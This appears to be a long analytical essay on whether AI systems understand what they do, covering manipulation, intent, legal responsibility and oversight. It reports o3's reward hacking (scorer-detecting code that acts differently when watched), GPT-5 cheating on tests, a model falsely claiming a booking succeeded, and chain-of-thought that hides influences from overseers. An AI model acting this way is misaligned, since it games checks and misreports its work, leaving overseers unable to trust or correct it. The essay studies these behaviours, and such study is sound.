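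Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching one set of symbols with another by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are stories and questions, and his replies are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. But he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

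The most common answer to Searle's Chinese Room argument is the systems reply, which holds that the whole system understands Chinese and the man is only one part of it, along with the rules and the stored symbols. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes this as a complaint that the thought experiment makes us focus on the wrong agent. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can answer that the man now contains two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle objects that the two are nothing alike, because the English one has the information that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only rules about which squiggle follows which.

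The dispute over the systems reply depends on whether a process in a person's head can amount to understanding that the person doesn't share. Searle thinks the idea is absurd and accuses his opponents of assuming what they need to prove. But he infers that the system doesn't understand from the fact that the man doesn't, and his opponents reject that inference.

Searle denies that a program's symbols are about anything, so his argument applies equally to the pattern, effects, intention and harm. He would call the thermostat's "representation" of temperature a metaphor, and he writes that a computer's understanding is zero, not partial. Since he grants from the start that the answers are perfect, no behaviour could count against him. His argument therefore gives no way to distinguish the pneumonia model from a system that can explain what is wrong with that model. Anyone deciding how far to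 trust each one needs other grounds for telling them apart.

In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), Dennett uses the phrase "competence without comprehension" for abilities that don't depend on understanding. Evolution produced well-designed animals without any designer who knew how to make them, and Alan Turing showed that a machine could do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. A cuckoo chick pushes its host's eggs out of the nest because this gets it more food, but neither the chick nor natural selection represents that reason. Dennett calls this a free-floating rationale. He contrasts the food sieve that a caddis fly larva builds with a lobster trap, which works in much the same way but whose makers can mostly explain its design.

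The idea fits several of the systems described so far. The simulated feed showed left-wing users right-wing posts for a reason, since those users later clicked more on posts from their own side. The robot hand also hovered in front of an object for a reason. Training could select each behaviour without anything having to represent the reason for it. Dennett's argument therefore explains how a system can act as if it represented effects and intention without representing either.

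Dennett doesn't think that machines are bound to stay like this. He argues that comprehension is built from parts that don't comprehend, and that it comes in degrees. As a system becomes more competent, he writes, the claim that it has no comprehension at all "sounds less and less persuasive". He puts Searle among the "mind creationists", who hold that human minds have something no such gradual process could reach. But Dennett doesn't say how much competence is enough, and he thinks the question has no good, principled answer. His account gives us reason to expect cases of partial comprehension, but no way to measure them.

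### The octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning, which depends on how words relate to things outside language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages. Eventually it can cut the cable and answer in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus has no useful advice, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

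On the four-part list, the octopus has the pattern but not the effects. Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller expect a lack of understanding to show in behaviour. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) nevertheless describes them as "completely dismissive" of the idea that language models can understand anything.

Critics have disputed both the conclusion and the comparison with an octopus. One group, quoted by Mitchell and Krakauer, holds that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because much of a word's meaning lies in its role among other concepts. *The Singleton Fallacy* defends language models by appealing to Dennett's intentional stance, which explains behaviour as if it came from beliefs and goals. The octopus also overheard only two people, whereas a language model trains on an enormous amount of text, including advice about bears. Many models no longer learn from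 text alone. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that many of the most powerful ones also process images, audio or video, and a coding agent can run its program and see whether it crashes. The argument about form still stands, but it applies directly to fewer systems than it did in 2020.

Mitchell and Krakauer found researchers evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could ever, in principle, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed that it could and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer contrast statistical correlations with the causal concepts that people use, a distinction close to the one between a pattern and its effects. They judged in 2022 that language models had shown only limited signs of the abilities that such concepts provide. They also raised the possibility that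 correlations on a vast scale might amount to a different, nonhuman kind of understanding, which neither side's view left much room for.

Some sceptics make the weak argument that a system trained only to predict the next word can only repeat patterns it has memorised. Keller and Eisenmann answer that this misunderstands optimisation, because a simple objective doesn't limit how complicated the means of achieving it can become. Natural selection is an example.

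### Explaining a concept without being able to use it

Language models sometimes fail in ways that a person with the same knowledge would not. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure these failures. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

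Exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, so a few questions will reveal it. To make this precise, let f(x) be 1 if a person or system accepts x as a correct use or statement of a concept and 0 if not, and let f* be the correct version of f. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any human who agrees with f* on all of them agrees with f* everywhere. A system has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on the keystone but not everywhere. Passing an exam designed for humans therefore doesn't prove that a model understands the concept.

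The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. The next table shows how well the models used the concepts they had just defined correctly. The published rate for classification is doubled so that 1 means random guessing, and the last column gives the rate before doubling.

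| Task | Published rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or stops fitting | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues then asked models to judge examples they had produced. On average, the judgement contradicted the original about 11% of the time, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In a third procedure, models wrote and answered new questions related to one they had answered correctly, then graded their own answers. The grade was wrong by the researchers' standard about 31% of the time.

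These results concern the pattern, the least demanding item on the list, so they challenge the view that a fluent explanation proves understanding. They are weaker evidence that models misunderstand in a specifically nonhuman way, because a careless slip counts the same as a deep confusion, and the claim that people wouldn't make these errors rests on examples rather than a human comparison group. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

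Tests of whether models can track other people's beliefs also give mixed results. This ability matters for intention and harm, since both depend on what somebody else thinks or wants. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study by Kosinski with 40 newly written stories in which a character has a false belief, for example because someone moved an object while the character was out. GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old child. But Ullman found that small changes to a story could make the older GPT-3.5 fail. In the standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that the character would expect chocolate.

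In later work by Pi and colleagues on modified stories like Ullman's, many of the errors disappeared when the story spelled out what followed from details such as a transparent bag, for instance that the character could see what was inside. This suggests that the models could follow what a person would believe, but had failed to infer that the character could see through the plastic.

### Looking inside the model

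A model can get an answer wrong through carelessness or right from memory, so researchers also examine what happens inside it. According to Keller and Eisenmann, earlier work has found artificial neurons that respond to specific concepts, and circuits that support multi-step reasoning.

In a study published in 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found internal activity representing Texas, although the question didn't mention it. When they replaced this activity with the equivalent for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This shows that the model used its representation of Texas to produce the original answer.

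The 2026 experiments on malicious personas used the same kind of test on something closer to harm, although researchers still dispute what the altered activity represents. Betley's team provided similar evidence without looking inside the model, by comparing insecure code with the same code labelled as course material. The code was identical, so the model must have been sensitive to its purpose. This comparison is close to the test for harm in the table above, which changes only the consequences for other people.

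These findings concern particular concepts in particular models. Keller and Eisenmann stress that such methods are still far from explaining everything language models do, and nobody can yet inspect a chat model the way Caruana's doctors could inspect a graph for asthma.

### What models say about their own exploits

A coding agent that games its tests may have misunderstood what the user wanted, or it may have represented the user's wishes correctly and gamed the tests anyway. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) offers some of the best evidence from OpenAI's o3 on this question.

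In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer checked the program's output against the right answer and timed it. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the answer the scorer had already computed and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also switched off a step the timing depended on, so it seemed to run almost instantly. If the program found no stored answer, it switched the step back on and did the real calculation.

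Because of that second branch, the program behaves one way when the scorer is running and another way when it isn't, and o3 wrote comments explaining the difference. We can conclude, without taking the model's word for anything, that o3 represented its code's effect on the score separately from the job the code was supposed to do.

When METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its exploits did fit the user's intention, so it was not simply answering "no" whenever a question sounded suspicious. METR contrasts o3 with the system that steered a boat in circles for points in the game CoastRunners. That system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played.

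A later answer doesn't prove that o3 represented the conflict while writing the code, because the question may have prompted the comparison. Changing the instructions is a better test. If o3 exploited scorers because it lacked information about the user's intention, supplying that information should have stopped it. On a different task, METR ran o3 20 times with each of several prompts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives an exploit rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. With so few runs, the rise could easily be due to chance, but the rate clearly didn't fall much. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs.

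METR suggests a less damning possibility. The model may have treated some tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, and it could probably tell that the story about the scientists was contrived. Exploits were also rare overall, appearing in only 0.7% of runs on METR's main set of tasks, though they eventually appeared in every run of one task from another set. But a lack of information about what the user intended can't explain the results on the tasks where o3 itself answered that the plan was not what the user wanted. METR attributes the behavior to training that rewarded high scores, however the model got them.

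More recent models show the same combination of knowledge and misbehaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in a security incident reasoned about how they would be scored and recognised that their actions fell outside their assigned tasks.

### Four systems compared

The table compares four kinds of system against the four-part list. The entries for the chat model are judgements based on the evidence above, much of which comes from models at least a year older.

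| System | Pattern | Effects | Intention | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Feed that maximises clicks | Yes | Only as expected clicks | No | No |
| CoinRun agent | Yes | Only as expected reward | No | No |
| Chat model of 2026 | Yes, with gaps | In part | Often | Often |

The pneumonia model understands nothing about what it is doing beyond the pattern that any trained model must have, and the same is true of a feed that only predicts the next click. A feed that plans ahead understands slightly more, because its estimates include the later clicks that a post will lead to. But it would store the same numbers whether those clicks came from a new interest in gardening or from growing contempt for the neighbours. The CoinRun agent is much like the feed that plans ahead, because its critic estimated future reward, and the reward was the only information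 it received about what the designers intended.

A chat model is trained on a huge amount of writing about what people want and what hurts them, and the evidence suggests that some of this affects its behaviour. It probably understands the effects of its behaviour least well. It may be able to explain that flattery can make people less willing to apologise, but it usually gets no information about whether the person it has just flattered went on to apologise. Whether it understands what it is doing may also vary from one answer to the next. When it agrees with a user's mistake, it may have failed to detect the mistake, or it may have detected it and agreed anyway because agreement had earned more reward in training.

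The two cases call for different remedies. The pneumonia model went wrong because it had no information about intensive care, and a doctor who knew about intensive care could correct the error by editing one graph. o3 kept exploiting the scorer after being told which methods the designer intended, and it cannot be shown to have lacked that information beforehand.

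## Harm without intention: manipulation, deception and responsibility

A feed can learn to shift its users' tastes without any concept of a user. It may seem wrong to call this manipulation, because people who manipulate others usually know whom they are manipulating and what they want from them. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how far the word can apply to a machine whose designers never meant it to manipulate anyone. They describe four things a definition might include. The last column applies each to the feed in the earlier worked example, which gave up a few clicks at first to make a user click more later.

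| | Meaning | The feed |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The behaviour raises the system's reward in training | Yes |
| Intent | We can understand the system as planning how the behaviour will serve an objective | Disputed |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is changing what they do, believe or prefer | Usually |
| Harm | The person would have been better off without the behaviour | Depends on the new taste |

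Influence is covert when users are unaware of it, so a system can influence them covertly without hiding anything on purpose. It also doesn't have to show them anything false. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can mention some recent crashes, and a feed could likewise mislead people with a selection of true posts.

Harm is harder to judge, because people change anyway and some influence is welcome. Software that chooses the order of maths exercises, for example, is supposed to change what students believe. To say that a feed made someone worse off, we have to compare them with how they would have turned out without it. Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing this comparison involves a value judgement.

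### Why intent is disputed

A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent covers too much. Suppose a feed is still choosing posts at random early in its training, and happens to show one user a series of posts that upsets him and keeps him scrolling. The behaviour is covert and harmful, and it earns reward, but it is accidental and the feed may never repeat it.

Including intent creates a different problem, because researchers disagree on how to measure it in a machine. Several proposals require knowing what the system predicts and what it is trying to achieve, both of which are hard to extract from a neural network. Philosophers also disagree about what intent manipulation requires in people. According to Carroll and colleagues, some hold that manipulation is intentional by definition, while Marcia Baron argues that manipulators needn't be aware that they intend to manipulate, as long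 as they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it.

Intent can determine whether conduct is legal. American rules against market manipulation require it, while British rules don't. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques when someone uses them "purposefully". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues that a system can meet a suitable definition of intent without reasoning or planning as a human does.

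### A test based on behaviour

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that researchers can test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been certain to happen anyway. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow without her. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

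In symbols, an agent that follows policy π intends an outcome if there is some other policy π′ for which

U(π) ≤ U(π′, with the outcome fixed as π would have made it)

where U is expected utility, meaning how well the agent expects to do by its own objective. The full definition also handles agents with several reasons for acting, and it excludes any outcome that isn't needed to make the inequality true.

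The planning feed meets this condition. It gets 76 clicks from 100 recommendations by showing provocative items throughout. If it started with ten ordinary items, it would get only 73, because the user would acquire the new taste later. But if the user were certain to acquire that taste after ten recommendations, regardless of what they contained, starting with ordinary items would get 77. A learner that adapts would therefore stop starting with provocative items, which get fewer clicks at first. Under the test, the shift in the user's taste counts as intended, although nothing in the feed represents a person.

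A feed might instead show provocative items only because it predicts the next click and those items are the most clickable from the start. Its users' tastes may shift just as far, and the harm can be the same as from a feed that intends the shift. But this feed would show the same items next even if the shift were already certain, so the shift is a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car.

Whether the planning feed passes the test depends on what we count as the agent. If engineers freeze the feed's parameters, it may keep showing provocative items at the start even when doing so no longer brings any gain, and then it fails. Any intention therefore belongs to the feed together with the training that keeps updating it.

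### Merit or flaw

Researchers can apply the definition without knowing what a system believes, which is its main merit. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that a user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew an aspirin. It told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When told that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin unless the user was allergic. Under the definition, its first answer counts as intended to get the user to seek help.

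However, the behavioural version covers almost anything that adapts. A thermostat turns the heater off if the room is sure to stay warm anyway, so by this definition it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition is very broad, and say it suits a system better the more closely that system resembles a rational agent. They prove that the behavioural test agrees with one based on the agent's own beliefs and goals if the agent always finds the best policy, whatever changes in its environment, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions approximately at best.

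The test can also give strange results. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user named the explosive and added that they already knew how to make it. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was certain, so the test, naively interpreted, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised the instructions from the start, and the new wording made it put more weight on avoiding harm. In that case, they say, the teaching may have been intentional.

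The definition is also too narrow for some purposes. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it doesn't need the passengers to die, but the law can still treat their deaths as intended because they were almost certain to follow. Ward and colleagues leave out this indirect kind of intent. Under their definition, if a feed makes people angrier only as a by-product of optimizing for clicks, the anger would not count as intended, however predictable it was.

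Whether the definition is too broad depends on what it is used for. A broad definition helps engineers, because a system rewarded in training for influencing users may find another way to do so when one is blocked. But meeting the definition is no reason to blame the system, just as we don't blame a thermostat for an overheated room.

### Deception and other minds

On a more traditional view, intentions depend on an agent's beliefs and desires. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

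A stricter version of this view requires a manipulator to have beliefs about the other person's mind, such as what they want and how they will react. By this standard, the planning feed does not intend to manipulate anyone, because it stores only counts and expected clicks. A defender of the behavioural test can reply that the feed still exploits how people react, and that its lack of beliefs about its users does not make them any better off.

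The stricter view is more convincing for deception. Carroll and colleagues report broad agreement that a deceiver intends someone else to believe something the deceiver believes is false. This requires a belief about the world and an aim about what someone else believes. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object needed neither of these to mislead its evaluators, so we have no reason to say it deceived them.

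Chat models are better candidates for intentional deception. In the experiments with simulated users, a model learned to claim that a booking had succeeded even though its input showed that the booking tool had failed. Researchers could test whether the model aimed to create a false belief by letting the user see the error message too. If the model then stopped claiming success, that would be evidence that its answer depended on what the user would believe. The evidence would not be conclusive, because the model might only have learned that such claims get bad ratings when the user can see an error message.

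### The responsibility gap

The law can often avoid the question of what a machine intends. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that we can attribute intention to a system by looking at its designers, its users or the product's purpose. We can also ask whether somebody should have foreseen the harm, as negligence law does.

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that for machines that learn, there may be nobody whom we can justly hold responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

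1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine specifies what the machine will do, and this gives the operator control. If the machine works as specified, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, and nobody can read what a neural network has learned.
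4. Some of its actions are therefore ones that neither the manufacturer nor the operator could predict or control, so neither is responsible for them.
5. Society is not going to give up such machines, so it will face more and more harm for which nobody is responsible.

In one of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an expensive meeting. The maker can say that the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the delay doesn't prove that anybody built the lift badly.

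Critics can accept most of this and still reject the fourth step. The lift's maker couldn't have predicted that this executive would wait on that day, but could easily have foreseen that some people would wait a long time, and could have capped waits at five minutes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, though he regards this as a separate point. For feeds and chatbots it is the main point, since companies choose the reward, the tests and the release date. Carroll and colleagues likewise insist that attributing intent to a system doesn't absolve its designers, even when the system behaves unpredictably.

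Once the lift's maker has heard about the first missed meeting, it can no longer claim ignorance when the lift strands someone else. The same applies to the hospital software that predicted cost instead of need. Once the company had confirmed the software's racial bias, continuing to sell it unchanged would have been a decision to accept the harm.

Matthias also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, although a company can have one without the other. Many countries make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof that anyone was careless, so the gap is then at most one of moral blame. That gap still seems real when a careful developer has tested a system well and the system does a kind of harm that nobody could have expected, but few of the cases in this field are like that.

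### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. It learned partly from the messages people sent it. Some users set out to make it post abuse, in part by telling it to repeat their words, and it was soon posting racist and pro-Nazi messages. Microsoft took it down within about a day. We have no reason to think Tay represented what the messages meant or whom they would hurt.

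Microsoft could not have predicted the particular messages, so on Matthias's argument it lacked control over them. But it had decided to let strangers influence what Tay said in public, and a company that knew Twitter could have expected some of them to abuse this. Microsoft said that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one, and it took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. It could not have called the abuse an oversight if it had left Tay running for a second week. The users who taught Tay the abuse knew what they were doing, so they were responsible too.

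### What courts have decided about feeds

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first of thousands of similar lawsuits to reach trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom court papers call KGM, alleged that using YouTube and Instagram from a young age had led to addictive use and contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, a majority of the jurors found that:

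- Meta and YouTube were negligent in how they designed and ran their platforms, and this harmed her
- both companies knew that their platforms could harm minors and failed to warn users adequately
- both acted with "malice, oppression or fraud"

The jury awarded the plaintiff $6 million, and Meta must pay 70% of it. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) adds that the jury concluded the apps were deliberately built to be addictive, which goes further than the findings CBS News lists.

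The verdict doesn't settle whether feeds learn to change their users. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains that jurors had to disregard the content KGM saw, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Her lawyers concentrated on features that engineers chose, such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, whereas Matthias's argument concerns behaviour that a machine has learned. They had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not its only cause. Meta blamed other difficulties in her life, and Google said that YouTube isn't social media. The jury still found both companies responsible, and nobody had to prove that their software intended anything.

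The verdict is not final. A judge refused to overturn it (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), but Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

Later cases have led to settlements but few findings. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that in August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child safety on its platforms to end a trial over claims by 47 states. Later reports put the total at up to $18 billion or slightly more. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that the next test cases in Los Angeles were settled or withdrawn, most recently on 2 November. None of these cases produced a verdict on the platforms' design or on what the companies knew, and the companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people.

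Meta also faced two large penalties in New Mexico for other conduct. In March a jury ordered it to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators. In October a judge imposed a $25 billion penalty after a jury found that Meta had misled users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

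### Chatbots in court

Courts have decided much less about chatbots. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes a ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that treated a chatbot as a product because the plaintiff's claims concerned specific features of its design. Product liability law generally doesn't cover services, so treating the chatbot as a product allowed such claims to be made. The ruling didn't establish that the design was defective.

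In February 2026, a California court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts because of a "sycophantic design" and inadequate safety testing. In October, lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits alleging negligence.

In April a federal judge let a lawsuit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide in Connecticut go ahead. The estate of the man who killed his mother claims that ChatGPT provoked the deaths. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes the ruling, which was about whether the suit duplicated another one over the same deaths. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to them.

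OpenAI's defence in a different set of cases, over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, is close to Matthias's argument. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that the company also argues ChatGPT is not a product. The first argument may be less effective against claims of sycophantic design, which concern how the model generally treats users. OpenAI publicly described the model's sycophancy in spring 2025, so plaintiffs can more easily show that it knew about the problem from then on. They would still have to prove that sycophancy caused the harm in their own case.

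## Why missing comprehension matters for oversight

Oversight should detect, correct and stop harmful behaviour while a system is in use, whereas courts decide who must pay after harm has happened. Most of our experience with oversight comes from overseeing other people.

A hospital manager supervising a new nurse can ask why she gave a patient a particular drug. If he tells her to check for allergies, he can expect her to do so even with drugs he never mentioned. He can explain what a wrong dose would do. If painkillers go missing, he can look for signs of bad intent, such as altered records.

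These methods depend on the nurse knowing what makes her act dangerous. She may know that she is giving the tablet from the blue box without knowing that she is giving penicillin to someone who is allergic to it. She then can't warn anyone about the allergy, and an investigator will find no bad intent, but the patient is in just as much danger.

The same reasoning, applied to machines, runs as follows:

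1. We oversee people partly by asking for reasons, giving general instructions, appealing to consequences and looking for bad intent.
2. Each method works only if the overseen party represents what it is doing under the description that matters.
3. Some learned systems don't.
4. The overseers of those systems therefore have to measure effects from outside.

Some machines can be overseen only by measuring their results from outside. Hospitals also measure results this way when they count infections and deaths, but they have other methods too.

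### Four methods tried on machines

The graphs of the pneumonia model that linked asthma with survival could provide a true but useless explanation of a patient's low risk score. They could correctly show that his asthma had lowered the calculated risk, but only a doctor could add that intensive care had kept such patients alive.

A feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks can't follow a general instruction such as "don't make people despise their neighbours", because it can't process written instructions. Engineers have to turn the instruction into a number, perhaps a penalty on posts that a classifier labels hostile, and that number is a new proxy that only approximates what the instruction meant. A chat model can take the instruction in words, but the results are uneven. Stricter instructions nearly ended GPT-5's cheating on impossible coding tests when the problems were self-contained,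 but reduced it much less on software repairs.

A person can act on a warning about something that has never happened to them. The agent that followed a misleading partner kept doing so even while it was losing reward. More training would probably have changed its behaviour, but the bad outcome has to occur, often many times, before training changes the parameters enough.

An investigator looking for bad intent would have cleared the robot hand that hovered in front of an object. The investigator would probably have been right that there was no plan to deceive the evaluators, but that finding would not have shown whether the hand was holding the object.

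People can oversee something that doesn't understand what it does by measuring its effects from outside, as engineers do with bridges and regulators do with medicines. Machine learning systems can be overseen in the same way. The practical danger is that people will oversee a system as if it were a colleague, which is tempting when it writes fluent English. Learned systems are also harder to test than medicines, because training pushes a system towards whatever its developers measure, whereas a pill's chemistry doesn't adapt to the measure used in its trial, and because companies keep retraining their systems after release.

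### High scores and no alarm

If a system doesn't represent a harm it causes, overseers who check it for warnings or malice will find neither. If the harm also raises the proxy used to score the system, or leaves it unchanged, the scores stay good while the harm grows. The hospital software, for example, predicted costs accurately, so its scores didn't reveal the bias that researchers found by counting patients' chronic conditions.

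A check on a model can seem independent of the proxy the model was trained to optimize when it isn't. Before the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic, OpenAI ran a trial that relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward signal. OpenAI also described its offline evaluations as a proxy for usefulness. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, but the problem in this case was the model agreeing with ordinary users who had doubtful plans.

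The aggregate figures were acceptable, and the only hint of trouble was that expert testers felt the model was slightly off. These testers spend hours talking to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". They compare whole conversations with a general idea of how the model should behave, so they can notice problems nobody has thought to measure. But their impressions can be too vague to identify the problem, as happened here.

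OpenAI's promise to give hands-on testing more weight seems right, but we know about these testers' unease because it turned out to be justified. The company has not published how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that proved harmless, so we can't judge from one case how much weight their unease should get when the metrics look good. It could at least justify a short delay while the testers collect the answers that bother them and someone works out how to measure what those answers have in common.

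People had also changed how they used the product. OpenAI wrote that requests for deeply personal advice had become much more common within a year, and that such advice had not been a primary focus of its safety work. A model could pass evaluations written for earlier uses and still do badly when people used it in new ways.

### When a system does understand people

Building systems that understand more may not solve the problem. In his World Economic Forum interview, Russell argues that future algorithms that represent people's minds and particular weaknesses could be much more effective at changing people than today's feeds. He admits that this feels a little like a paradox: "the better the AI, the worse the outcome".

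A feed that stores only counts has to try sequences of posts on many users to find out which ones work. A system with a good model of people could infer from one message that the writer is lonely and trusts it, then try an approach it has never used. The chat model trained on simulated users' ratings already used cues in the text, which a table of click counts cannot store, to identify the few users who rewarded harmful answers.

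Russell's claim assumes that the objective stays the same. Understanding people makes a system that maximises clicks more harmful, but it makes a system that really aims at their welfare more beneficial. A con artist and a good doctor may understand a frightened patient equally well, but only the doctor cares about the patient. A system without feelings can count as caring about a harm if representing the harm leads it to avoid the harm even when doing so lowers its score.

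To test whether a system cares what people want, we need one that clearly represents what they want, in a situation where acting on it would lower the system's score. METR's tests of o3 come close, since the model often kept planning exploits when the prompt described real consequences. The model may have treated the scenario as contrived, so this doesn't prove indifference, but a lack of vocabulary for the consequences can't explain why it continued.

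Comprehension still makes oversight easier in some ways. GPT-5 cheated far less on software repairs when it could stop and call for a person, an option that would be useless to a system that couldn't represent the conflict between the instructions and the tests. Russell's objection therefore shows only that comprehension is not a safeguard by itself. It is no reason to worry less about systems without comprehension, which still can't warn anyone.

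### Whether a model's explanations can be trusted

Asking a chat model for its reasons seems to work because the model replies. Many recent models also write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

A model can give an unfaithful explanation without any motive to mislead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to add without any such guide.

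To measure whether a model's reasoning is faithful, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint towards one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026) reports those figures in *Lie to Me* and repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. For hints designed to invite sycophancy, the average was 53.9%, so in nearly half of these cases an overseer would have read reasoning that left out the hint's influence.

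How much does it help to read the reasoning, then? Suppose that something improper sways 10% of a model's answers, and that the reasoning mentions it 40% of the time when it happens and never otherwise. Among answers with clean reasoning, the proportion swayed is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90) = 6.25%

so a clean record lowers the risk only from 10% to about 6%. If the reasoning mentioned the influence 90% of the time, the risk would fall to about 1%. Reasoning that admits to a problem is strong evidence in either case. Reasoning that doesn't is worth much less, and how much less depends on the model.

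The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Young notes that three automatic ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Planted hints are also artificial, although *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in more natural settings too. For example, a model might give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it with different arguments. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful in these settings, but not entirely.

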